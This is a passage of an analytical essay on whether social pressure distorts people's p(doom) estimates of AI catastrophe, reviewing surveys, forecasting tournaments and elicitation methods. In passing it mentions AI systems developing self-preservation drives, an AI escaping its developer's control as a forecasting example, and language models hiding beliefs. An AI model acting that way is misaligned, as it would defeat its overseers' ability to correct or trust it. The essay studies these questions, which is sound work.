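The campaigner who blamed libertarianism for high estimates gives better evidence for Valentine's account when she describes how her own estimate changed. In 2023 she put the probability of the worst outcomes, including extinction and the collapse of society, at 20–40%. She later put existential risk at "more like 60%". She attributed some of the rise to progress in AI and to political events, but most of it to having felt scared and powerless every day in between. She thought others who had lived with the fear for longer must have been through the same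 thing. She is only one person, and the two figures may not cover the same outcomes, but few people have said so plainly that fear raised their estimate.

Fear can also lower an estimate, as with Antony in *The Seeker's Game* or the researchers who, Bengio thinks, look for reassurance. Valentine's account therefore needs a further reason why fear raises estimates in some circles, which may be that people there share the fear. A frightened person whose friends are also afraid gets sympathy for saying so, while one whose colleagues laugh at the fear has to deal with it alone and may find it easier to decide that nothing is wrong.

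A pessimist who exaggerates to win respect should give a lower number when she answers anonymously. One who is frightened believes her number, so she should give the same one anonymously and lower it only when she feels safer. But giving the same number anonymously wouldn't rule out status as a cause, because on Joshi's account a pessimist may now sincerely believe a number she first adopted for approval.

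## Do surveys and forecasting studies show distorted estimates?

If p(doom) estimates in a large population ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, and everyone above 50% joined one group while everyone below 50% joined another, the groups would average 75% and 25%. This gap would appear even if nobody had felt pressure, changed their mind or misreported a view. If the members of each group then conformed by moving a fifth of the way towards their group's average, the averages would not change. A survey that compares the averages would therefore find the same gap with or without social pressure.

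Most surveys of p(doom) compare different people at a single moment, so they can't show whether a community changes its members' estimates or attracts people who already hold them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate forecasting. The experts gave higher estimates of the risk from AI, and 42% of them had attended effective-altruist meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could be because worried people go to meetups or because meetups make people worried.

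### Missing arguments

Sorting can affect arguments as well as people. In the essay where Nuño Sempere described social pressure in the Bay Area, he also worried that a small, clever community had spent years building the case that AI is dangerous, while no community had put similar effort into the case against. A fellow forecaster compared this with Christian apologetics, where far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders can sincerely feel that they win every argument.

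The forecaster thought something similar happens to people who first hear about AI risk. Someone who thinks the chance can't be more than one in a million will probably go and work on something else. Her objections might become very good if she spent years on them, but she has no reason to. A newcomer who later reads everything available and weighs it fairly will therefore come away too worried, even if she doesn't care what anyone thinks of her.

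Rob Bensinger doubted that this effect was large. He thought people might even have put more effort into arguments against AI risk, but shallower effort, like that of winning a water-cooler argument or writing an editorial. He also thought that rationalists and effective altruists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do. Finally, he thought the field was old enough for an imbalance to matter less, because which side is looking harder matters much less in the search for the thousandth argument than for the tenth.

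This last point depends on good arguments running out. Suppose each unit of effort finds half of a side's undiscovered arguments, and the worried side always puts in ten times as much effort. After ten units of effort against one, the worried side has found nearly all its arguments and the sceptics have found half of theirs. After fifty units against five, the sceptics have found 97% of theirs, so the imbalance hardly matters. But shallow effort may keep producing the same few objections, and Bensinger himself thought much of the sceptics' effort was shallow. He is right that readers can examine the arguments directly, but they would still miss any that nobody has written.

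### Who answers, and what they answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers four times since 2016 and defends its methods in its *FAQ*. In 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and published the answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Another team surveyed a similar group around the same time. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees.

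The newest expert figures come from a standing panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). An audience at Harvard also answered an anonymous poll in March 2026, after a talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. These are the median answers:

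| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 machine learning authors (AI Impacts, 2023) | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 44 AI risk researchers (Bensinger, 2021) | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI doesn't do what the people deploying it intended | 30% |
| 75 AI risk researchers (the other team) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% |
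| 59 summit attendees (2026) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | AI kills over 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| 89 audience members (Harvard, 2026) | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 70% |

The questions differ too much for the last column to be read as a ranking of how worried each group is. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to assume slow AI progress instead of rapid progress, their median fell from 10% to 2%, even though their audience was the same. Someone who quoted the 2% from one expert and the 10% from another could easily make them seem to disagree when they don't.

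The Harvard audience answered on the assumption that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies, which should raise the estimate. They had also chosen to spend an evening on a book that predicts human extinction. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about students or AI researchers in general, but it does show that people will give very high estimates anonymously.

A commenter objected that both selection and social influence had shaped the summit survey's results. The commenter wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by prominent people who held those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of leaders in the field. One organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the commenter suggested, since many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The complaint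 was mainly about which risks the attendees wanted to prioritise, but it applies equally to the probabilities they gave.

### Machine learning researchers

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. It offered them $50, promised anonymity and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5% among both university and industry researchers. If working in industry led people to believe the risk was lower, we might expect a lower median from industry researchers. However, few of them work on the safety teams discussed earlier, and an anonymous survey can't detect people who give a lower number only in public.

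People who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts uses this to argue that the result wasn't caused by committed worriers volunteering in large numbers. The argument is good, and it also counts against a simple social explanation of the figure, because someone who has discussed the subject a few times at most probably isn't seeking status on LessWrong. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

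Some sceptics chose not to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. AI Impacts replies that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions can't have driven many away once they had started. It knows less about people who never started. In 2024 it invited them to explain why, and two of the twelve who did cited consequences they expected from such research.

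For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, which avoided Dietterich's problem. Only 3% named existential risk. In an article on the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the British research programme Responsible AI UK contrasts the answers with headlines about extinction.

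The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see. Their samples also differ. AI Impacts puts the response rate for the open question at 4%.

The 2023 survey also contains rare evidence about how researchers regard people who worry about AI. Of 671 researchers asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, about 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A researcher who thinks this might well assume that a colleague with a high p(doom) doesn't know the field. But the question was about people in general, and many respondents may have been thinking of the public. Most researchers in the survey themselves put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5% or more.

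### Knowing the vocabulary

Surveys could also help explain why experts disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses without collecting personal information. He asked respondents how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, including that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, industry staff averaged 3.57 for that statement, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

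Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Among people who knew little about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well.

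Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, not disagreement with it. This may be true, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim of overstatement was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It is also unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who join a community of worried researchers learn its vocabulary and may also come to share its worry, through friendship or a wish to belong. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge, where they would have encountered the concepts and the worried people at the same time.

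Some respondents also seem to have understood much of the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. About half of all respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most knew little or nothing about the term. A vocabulary test therefore partly measures what people read and whom they talk to. Field also found that the more worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to say that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

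If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle to concern about AI, reading them should make people more concerned. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short passages: three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Participants were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to show that the passages had any effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the study. A better test would be to teach the concepts thoroughly to researchers who have no contact with the safety community, then check whether they become as worried as people who learned them inside it.

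### Who is asking?

Bensinger's survey has the largest gap between employers. The five MIRI researchers discussed earlier gave an average estimate of 80%, while the OpenAI respondents averaged about 21%. But people choose employers partly based on how worried they already are, and we can't learn much about an employer's influence from five people.

The other team's results are harder to explain. Their survey counted catastrophes from misuse, so its estimates should have been higher than Bensinger's, but its median was 10% and his was 30%. MIRI staff made up a larger share of his sample, but removing their five answers would only have lowered his average from 40% to about 35%.

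In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger and someone who had worked on the other survey discussed other possible causes of the gap. Bensinger had let people enter any probability. The other survey offered a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have suggested that low answers were normal. Bensinger also worked at MIRI, and respondents knew that he thought the risk was high. Some may have wanted to please him or to seem sensible to him, since he could see their names even though he removed them before publishing the answers.

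If respondents did raise their numbers for Bensinger, this would be a clear case of an estimate changing with its audience. Researchers could test for this by sending the same questions to a random half of the sample under the name of a well-known pessimist and to the other half under the name of a well-known sceptic. AI Impacts came close to this in 2022, when it put different combinations of names and logos on its invitations, including those of MIRI and Oxford. The combinations made no systematic difference to the response rate, which AI Impacts was trying to raise, but it didn't report whether the answers differed.

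Bensinger also checked his own 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently ruin much of the future. In his survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did so on a similar question. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but also that his claim might have been wrong. If even a well-connected researcher can overestimate his colleagues' pessimism, a newcomer could feel pressure to match a norm that few people hold.

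### Named and anonymous answers

Nobody appears to have published a study that asked the same people for their p(doom) both under their own names and anonymously, so there is no measurement of how far stated estimates differ from private ones, or in which direction. No study seems to have followed people's private estimates as they moved between communities, or measured how much respect a given estimate earns.

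The closest evidence of distortion is testimony in the comments on Bensinger's survey results. A commenter who kept a database of published estimates noticed that the survey's figures were about the fourth highest of roughly fifteen. One possible reason was that people lower their estimates in public to avoid seeming weird. A respondent noticed that he had done something similar in two conversations with people he expected to put off, giving unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI.

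The same person had felt uneasy about a 2020 survey of researchers. He wanted to answer 65% to questions where he expected respected effective altruists to say 10%, and worried about making himself or the community look strange. He believed the survey was anonymous and gave his real numbers. His account is more direct than most because he noticed the change in his own answers and hadn't intended it. The change he describes was towards less alarm, even among people who study these risks, whereas such circles are usually suspected of rewarding more alarm.

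Bensinger had similar suspicions. He thought someone who calls a risk unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a "doomsday-prophet crackpot". The commenter with the database objected that if publicity lowers estimates, anonymous surveys should produce higher ones. Three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's. The objection is fair, but those surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't establish whether publicity lowers estimates either.

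Some newer studies use anonymity as a precaution. In late 2025, a panel of experts anonymously rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds and judged each more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, this method limits the pressure to conform. Anonymity protects the panellists' reputations, but they saw one another's reasoning between rounds and could still drift towards the majority. There was no second panel whose members answered under their own names, so we can't tell what difference the anonymity made.

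### Months of argument

If people adjust their estimates to suit those around them, long discussions between optimists and pessimists might bring their numbers closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The strict definition covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover, such as a population below one million for a million years. After long discussion, neither group had moved much.

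This counts against the idea that people simply move towards the views of whoever they are talking to. But it is consistent with both sincere disagreement and loyalty to a group outside the study. The concerned participants were all experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so each side could return to colleagues who largely agreed with it. A participant who had conceded the argument might have had to explain the change of mind to those colleagues.

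The 2022 tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, explains that forecasters estimated extinction separately from catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Estimates for extinction by AI still ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers and seven people who answered exactly zero.

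By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had definite answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. If the experts' social circle had badly distorted their judgement in general, they should have done worse. However, the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and a person can forecast the next three years well while being badly wrong about extinction.

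In the institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. This makes the superforecasters look less like committed optimists, because people who wanted a reputation for dismissing AI risk would be unlikely to give the highest estimate.

### What does 5% mean?

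Some forum users suspect that people say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule doom out. If they are right, people who all say 5% may agree on what sounds responsible without agreeing on the probability.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents use 5% this way. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and thinks she has to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1. And if people who answer 5% really mean less than 1%, it is hard to say what the many people who answer 10% or 50% mean. This is a reasonable defence of the survey's median, but it assumes that people have a definite small number in mind. Many may just have a feeling of moderate worry that they turn into a number when asked.

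An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people with the same feeling about AI risk can give very different estimates depending on how the question is asked. Members of the public who were asked in the usual way for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI gave a median answer of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts points out that only one study has found such an extreme effect, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

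AI researchers' answers also look imprecise. In the 2023 survey, random subsets of respondents got different versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment through AI advances in general, but 10% for the same outcome through people's inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Researchers also gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years when given probabilities and asked for years, but within 34 years when given years and asked for probabilities. Any effect of status would have to be large to be detectable amid these inconsistencies.

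Rounding should produce clusters of answers at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% regardless of the audience, whereas a social norm tied to status should produce a popular answer that changes with the audience and becomes less common when people answer anonymously. The machine learning survey fits rounding better, because its anonymous respondents gave a median of 5% even when they had barely thought about the subject. However, the median can be 5% without many people answering exactly 5%.

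The lowest estimate among the 59 people at the 2026 summit was 5%. This fits the earlier suggestion that 5% is about as low as a person in these circles can go and still seem to take the danger seriously. Selection could also explain it, since organisers of a meeting on existential risk are unlikely to invite many people who think the risk is tiny. The question also covered every cause of catastrophe, so someone could have answered 5% while putting the risk from AI at only 2%.

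### Money as a test of belief

Economists often trust what people do with money more than what they say. Willingness to borrow is an imperfect test of pessimism about AI, because a pessimist can still expect to lose money on a loan even though nobody has to repay it after the world ends. Suppose she borrows $10,000 and will owe $20,000 in ten years, an interest rate of about 7%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will be dead by then, she expects to repay $16,000 on average, $6,000 more than she borrowed. Leaving aside any preference for having money sooner, she would need a ten-year p(doom) above 50% to come out ahead.

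Declining to borrow is therefore no evidence that someone with a p(doom) of 20% is insincere. Oliver Habryka's objection to Vasco Grilo's loan idea applies even to people above 50%, since they may be unable to repay what they spend if the world survives. Daniel Kokotajlo's unpaid student loans and car finance show that he was willing to act on his beliefs in small ways. For most people, a mortgage is better evidence of their income than of their p(doom).

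An ordinary bet has the opposite difficulty, because a pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect. The sceptic could pay her now and get the money back with interest if humanity survives, but that is just another loan. Grilo also offered to bet on milder events that both sides could survive, such as a doubling of global unemployment or a fall in the world's population below seven billion within a few years. But someone who expects AI to seem safe and useful until it suddenly isn't could decline both bets and still have a very high p(doom).

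One person who disliked the loan idea had taken a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on AI risk, and had also increased their spending. This is stronger evidence of sincerity than most bets would be, since few people give up that much money for a belief they don't hold. But it doesn't show what the person's p(doom) was, because 5% could justify the same pay cut as 80%. Sacrifices and bold public bets can also earn admiration, so adding money doesn't necessarily remove status as a motive.

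### Changing one's mind in both directions

A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her own estimate will move. If she puts a risk at 40% today but knows she will put it at 60% next year, she already has reason to say 60%. If she thinks she is equally likely to get good news that would lower her estimate to 20% or bad news that would raise it to 60%, 40% is right because it is the average. A person who revises only upwards, year after year, has either had repeated bad surprises or is giving too little weight to good news.

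Very few studies survey the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in summer 2025 and about nine months later. They rated AI's expected effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Roughly 15% raised their forecast by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed close to their first answer. The average forecast rose in both groups. If everyone had been following the same fashion, their forecasts would probably have moved more uniformly. But the scale measures importance, and a technology can be important without being dangerous.

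The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has revised its dates in both directions. In 2025, Kokotajlo, one of its members, moved his own forecast later by about a year. In January 2026, his 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, which shows much more uncertainty than his reputation would suggest. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, sharply shortened its forecasts. Everyone who wrote the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

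The delay in 2025 is better evidence of honesty than the later return to 2027. People who are famous for a scenario with a year in its title have an obvious reason to defend that year, and Kokotajlo moved away from it while critics were waiting to say he had been wrong. The change in November brought the forecast back towards the title, so it could have been welcome for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Other forecasters' timelines also shortened in 2026, perhaps because everyone was responding to the same rapid progress, or partly to one another. All these revisions concern *when* powerful AI will arrive, and someone could change that date repeatedly without changing her estimate of whether it will kill us.

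## How can a private estimate be drawn out despite social pressure?

Researchers who study vote buying, drug use or racial prejudice have developed several ways to get honest answers from people who have reasons to hide them. Most of these methods would also work, in principle, for p(doom).

### Anonymous polls

Suppose an organiser randomly divides 200 forum members into two equal groups. One group signs its estimates, while the other submits them on a form that collects no names. If the signed estimates average 40% and the unsigned ones 30%, having to sign has probably raised the estimates people give. The division has to be random because people who choose to answer anonymously may hold different views from those who don't mind signing.

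Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people misreport a sensitive view only when four conditions hold. They have in mind someone whose reaction matters to them, they think this person could learn or guess their answer, they think they know which answer the person prefers, and they expect bad consequences if they give a different one. Anonymity removes only the second condition, and only if respondents trust it. A researcher on a safety team of six may not trust it if the form asks for her employer, job and years of experience.

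Anonymity does not remove every social pressure. Someone who prides herself on not being a doomer may avoid writing 60%, even on a form that nobody could trace to her, because the answer would conflict with her self-image. Others worry about their community's reputation, which a high anonymous answer can still affect by raising the published average. One respondent feared in 2020 that high answers would make effective altruists look strange. Anonymity also does not reveal a group's influence on someone who now sincerely shares its view.

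### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researcher. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups. The first group gets four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have worked in more than one country". The second group gets the same four and a sensitive fifth, such as "AI will probably cause human extinction this century". People in both groups say how many of the statements they accept, but not which ones.

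If the first group accepts 2.1 statements on average and the second accepts 2.4, the fifth statement accounts for the difference of 0.3, so about 30% of people accept it. If only 20% admit to this view when asked directly, about a third of those who hold it are hiding it. But anyone who accepts all five statements reveals that she holds the view, so the harmless statements should include some that few people accept.

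Blair and colleagues describe a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The survey found similar numbers of people who had received money from politicians whether it used a list or a direct question, but the list revealed more people whose votes the money had influenced. Apparently people would admit to taking the money but not to being influenced by it.

A list experiment needs a lot of people, because only half of them see the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that, in a typical case, one needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 people, the direct question is more accurate overall unless social pressure shifts its result by more than 5.6 percentage points, according to the corrected figure in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. When Blair and colleagues compared decades of list experiments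 with direct questions, the shift was typically smaller than 10 points.

List experiments are too imprecise to be practical in small communities. If all 117 of the researchers whom Rob Bensinger contacted in 2021 had taken part in one, the standard error would have been about 17 percentage points. An estimate of 30% would then be compatible with almost nobody holding the view or with a majority holding it. AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers are large enough to reduce the standard error to about 4 points, which might be enough to detect a large group of hidden pessimists.

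Careless answers also make list experiments less accurate. Kuhn and Vivyan (2022), in *The Misreporting Trade-off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, ran list experiments about voting in two countries and checked the answers against records of who had voted. Respondents made so many mistakes unrelated to hiding the truth that direct questions had less error overall, even counting the lies.

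*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) proposes list experiments for finding beliefs that language models hide. Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on AI researchers' p(doom). Such an experiment would show only what share of researchers accept a statement, not any individual's estimate.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question, such as whether her p(doom) is above 50%, and predicts how many others will give each answer. She scores points if her answer is more common than people predicted.

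The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share (a geometric mean). If 40% of people say "yes" when everyone predicted 20%, each "yes" scores ln(40/20), or about 0.69. The other 60% say "no", compared with a predicted 80%, so each "no" scores ln(60/80), or about −0.29. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to make them carefully.

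People trying to guess which answer will be surprisingly common should take their own view into account, because it is evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone on a forum initially thinks it equally likely that 20% or 60% of members privately put p(doom) above 50%. A member who does so herself should now consider the 60% figure three times as likely as the 20% one, because she would be three times as likely to hold her view if it were correct. She therefore expects 50% of members to share her view. By the same reasoning, a member with a lower estimate expects only 33% of members to put p(doom) above 50%.

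The average prediction will fall between 33% and 50%, so the pessimist expects "yes" to be more common than people predict. If everyone else is honest, her expected score is about 0.11 for "yes" and −0.19 for "no". The member with the lower estimate also has a higher expected score from answering honestly.

Prelec's result depends on several assumptions:

- People start with the same beliefs about how common each view might be, and differ only because they hold different views themselves.
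- There are many respondents, so one person's answer barely affects the totals.
- Each person expects the others to answer honestly.
- People care more about their score than about anything they would gain by lying.

The first assumption is doubtful for p(doom). Someone who has spent ten years in Berkeley and someone who has never read LessWrong will have very different ideas of what AI researchers think, even if their own estimates are the same. The last assumption is also doubtful if the prize is $20 and the respondent fears for her job, so the organiser would still need to keep answers confidential.

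*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, when a third of the items didn't exist. People paid according to their scores were more truthful. This is encouraging, but pretending to know a brand has much lower stakes than hiding a belief from colleagues. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on p(doom).

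### Reciprocal scoring

The truth serum rewards honesty, but an honest estimate can still be careless. Forecasting tournaments usually encourage care by paying for accuracy, which doesn't work for p(doom). In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest paying each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so if the other group's median is 6%, someone who says 16% loses 25 times as much as someone who says 8%.

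They illustrate the idea with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if all three agree. All three could win by saying zero. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does her research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. To win, Bob and Charlie then have to do the research too.

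Careful people still disagree about p(doom) after months of discussion, so reciprocal scoring can reward conformity. Karger and colleagues use a model very similar to the earlier conformity formula, with a prize in place of disapproval. Suppose a researcher believes 30%, expects the other group to say 5%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about stating her belief. She will say (30 + 4 × 5)/5, or 10%.

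To reduce this danger, Karger and colleagues recommend using forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has much reason to expect the other group to be biased. They also recommend large teams that share information, because a forecaster might leave out a good argument if she thinks the other group hasn't heard it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the argument, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

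In a test of reciprocal scoring, 1,284 people answered questions that would soon have definite answers, such as the weather and oil prices on a given date. By the main measure, people whose prize depended on matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people whose prize depended on matching the actual outcomes. Both groups did better than people whose answers didn't affect their chance of a prize. On a second measure, which accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the outcomes.

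In another trial, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies similarly. Their agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 280,000 and the real figure was just under 379,000. Afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said anonymously that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

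Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommended reciprocal scoring for long-term threats, and the Forecasting Research Institute used a version of it in its 2022 tournament. Forecasters gave their own estimates and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. A forecaster could therefore give 20% as her own estimate and predict 1% for the superforecasters without losing points. This removes the financial reason to conform, but the score also gives her no direct reason to report her own estimate honestly.

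Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that people who were better at predicting others' answers tended to think the risk was lower. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but the five experts who best predicted others' answers had a median of 0.24%. If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting AI, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. A high score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the people being predicted.

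### Reporting two numbers

People can also make honesty easier by giving two estimates, their independent impression and the one they reach after considering what others believe. According to *Independent impression*, Gregory Lewis called these "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". A researcher might tell her colleagues that she would put the risk at 2% based on the arguments alone, but that she plans her career around 10% because people she respects are more worried. She can then disagree with them without seeming to dismiss their judgement.

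Reporting only an estimate already adjusted for other people's views can exaggerate one person's influence. Suppose four researchers speak in turn, and their independent impressions are 80%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The first says 80%, and each of the others states a number halfway between her own impression and the average of what she has heard. The second then says 50%, the third 42.5% and the fourth about 39%. A listener who averages the four answers gets 53%, but the independent impressions average 35%. If the first speaker is famous, the others may give him even more weight.

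Giving an independent impression alongside a second estimate does little for someone who would lose her job over either number. It is also hard to set aside what friends think while judging an argument. If Joshi is right that approval affects which evidence seems convincing, an impression can feel independent when it isn't. An audience may also quote whichever of the two numbers it prefers.

A speaker can also define "doom" and state the estimate's deadline and conditions. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, though the two estimates used slightly different definitions of extinction. A superforecaster who gives only the first number may seem to consider AGI safer than she does.

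In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues took a more structured approach to AI risk by asking experts for networks of questions whose answers would tell people most about that risk. For example, an expert might put p(doom) at 20%, but say it would rise to 35% if an AI system escaped its developer's control by 2030 and fall to 15% otherwise. For these numbers to be consistent, she must give the escape a 25% chance. Status could affect any of the numbers, but in 2030 others can check whether the escape happened and whether she changed her estimate as she said she would.

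### Should people stop using p(doom)?

Isaac King's proposal to drop the term p(doom) got new support in 2026 from a LessWrong writer, who called it hopelessly vague and thought it made people fatalistic. Some people give a low number because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down, but listeners may take it to mean that nobody needs to slow down.

The writer preferred to ask people what had changed their minds. Someone who lowers her probability of doom from 99% to 90% after learning about a new safety technique still sounds desperate, but her odds of doom have fallen elevenfold, from 99:1 to 9:1. A listener can learn more from her reasons for that change than from the 90%. People may also find it easier to admit such a change than to announce a number that sounds wrong to their friends.

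One commenter replied that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than "P(doom) = 50%". The writer agreed that both are vague, but argued that "worried" is obviously so, whereas a number sounds precise. The distinction is fair, but a speaker can fix most of the problem by adding a definition and a date.

The host of *Doom Debates*, who regularly asks his interview guests for their p(doom), gave a stronger defence. He said that more than a third of them don't give an answer between 10% and 90%, and that their policy views often follow from this. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. A rough number can quickly show how far apart two people are, even if the difference between 30% and 70% may matter little.

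Another commenter pointed out that many AI safety researchers seem cheerful and rarely mention how bad they think things are. When someone asks how high the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist might about climate change. Some of them expect their listeners and their listeners' children to die, but this becomes clear only when someone asks for a number. A researcher who wants to please two audiences can tell both that she is "concerned", but she would find it harder to please both if they asked for a number and used the same definition.

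Lohn (2026) makes a more moderate case in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best available evidence about catastrophe, but says policymakers can ask for more than probabilities. He recommends other ways to express uncertainty, which could supplement p(doom).
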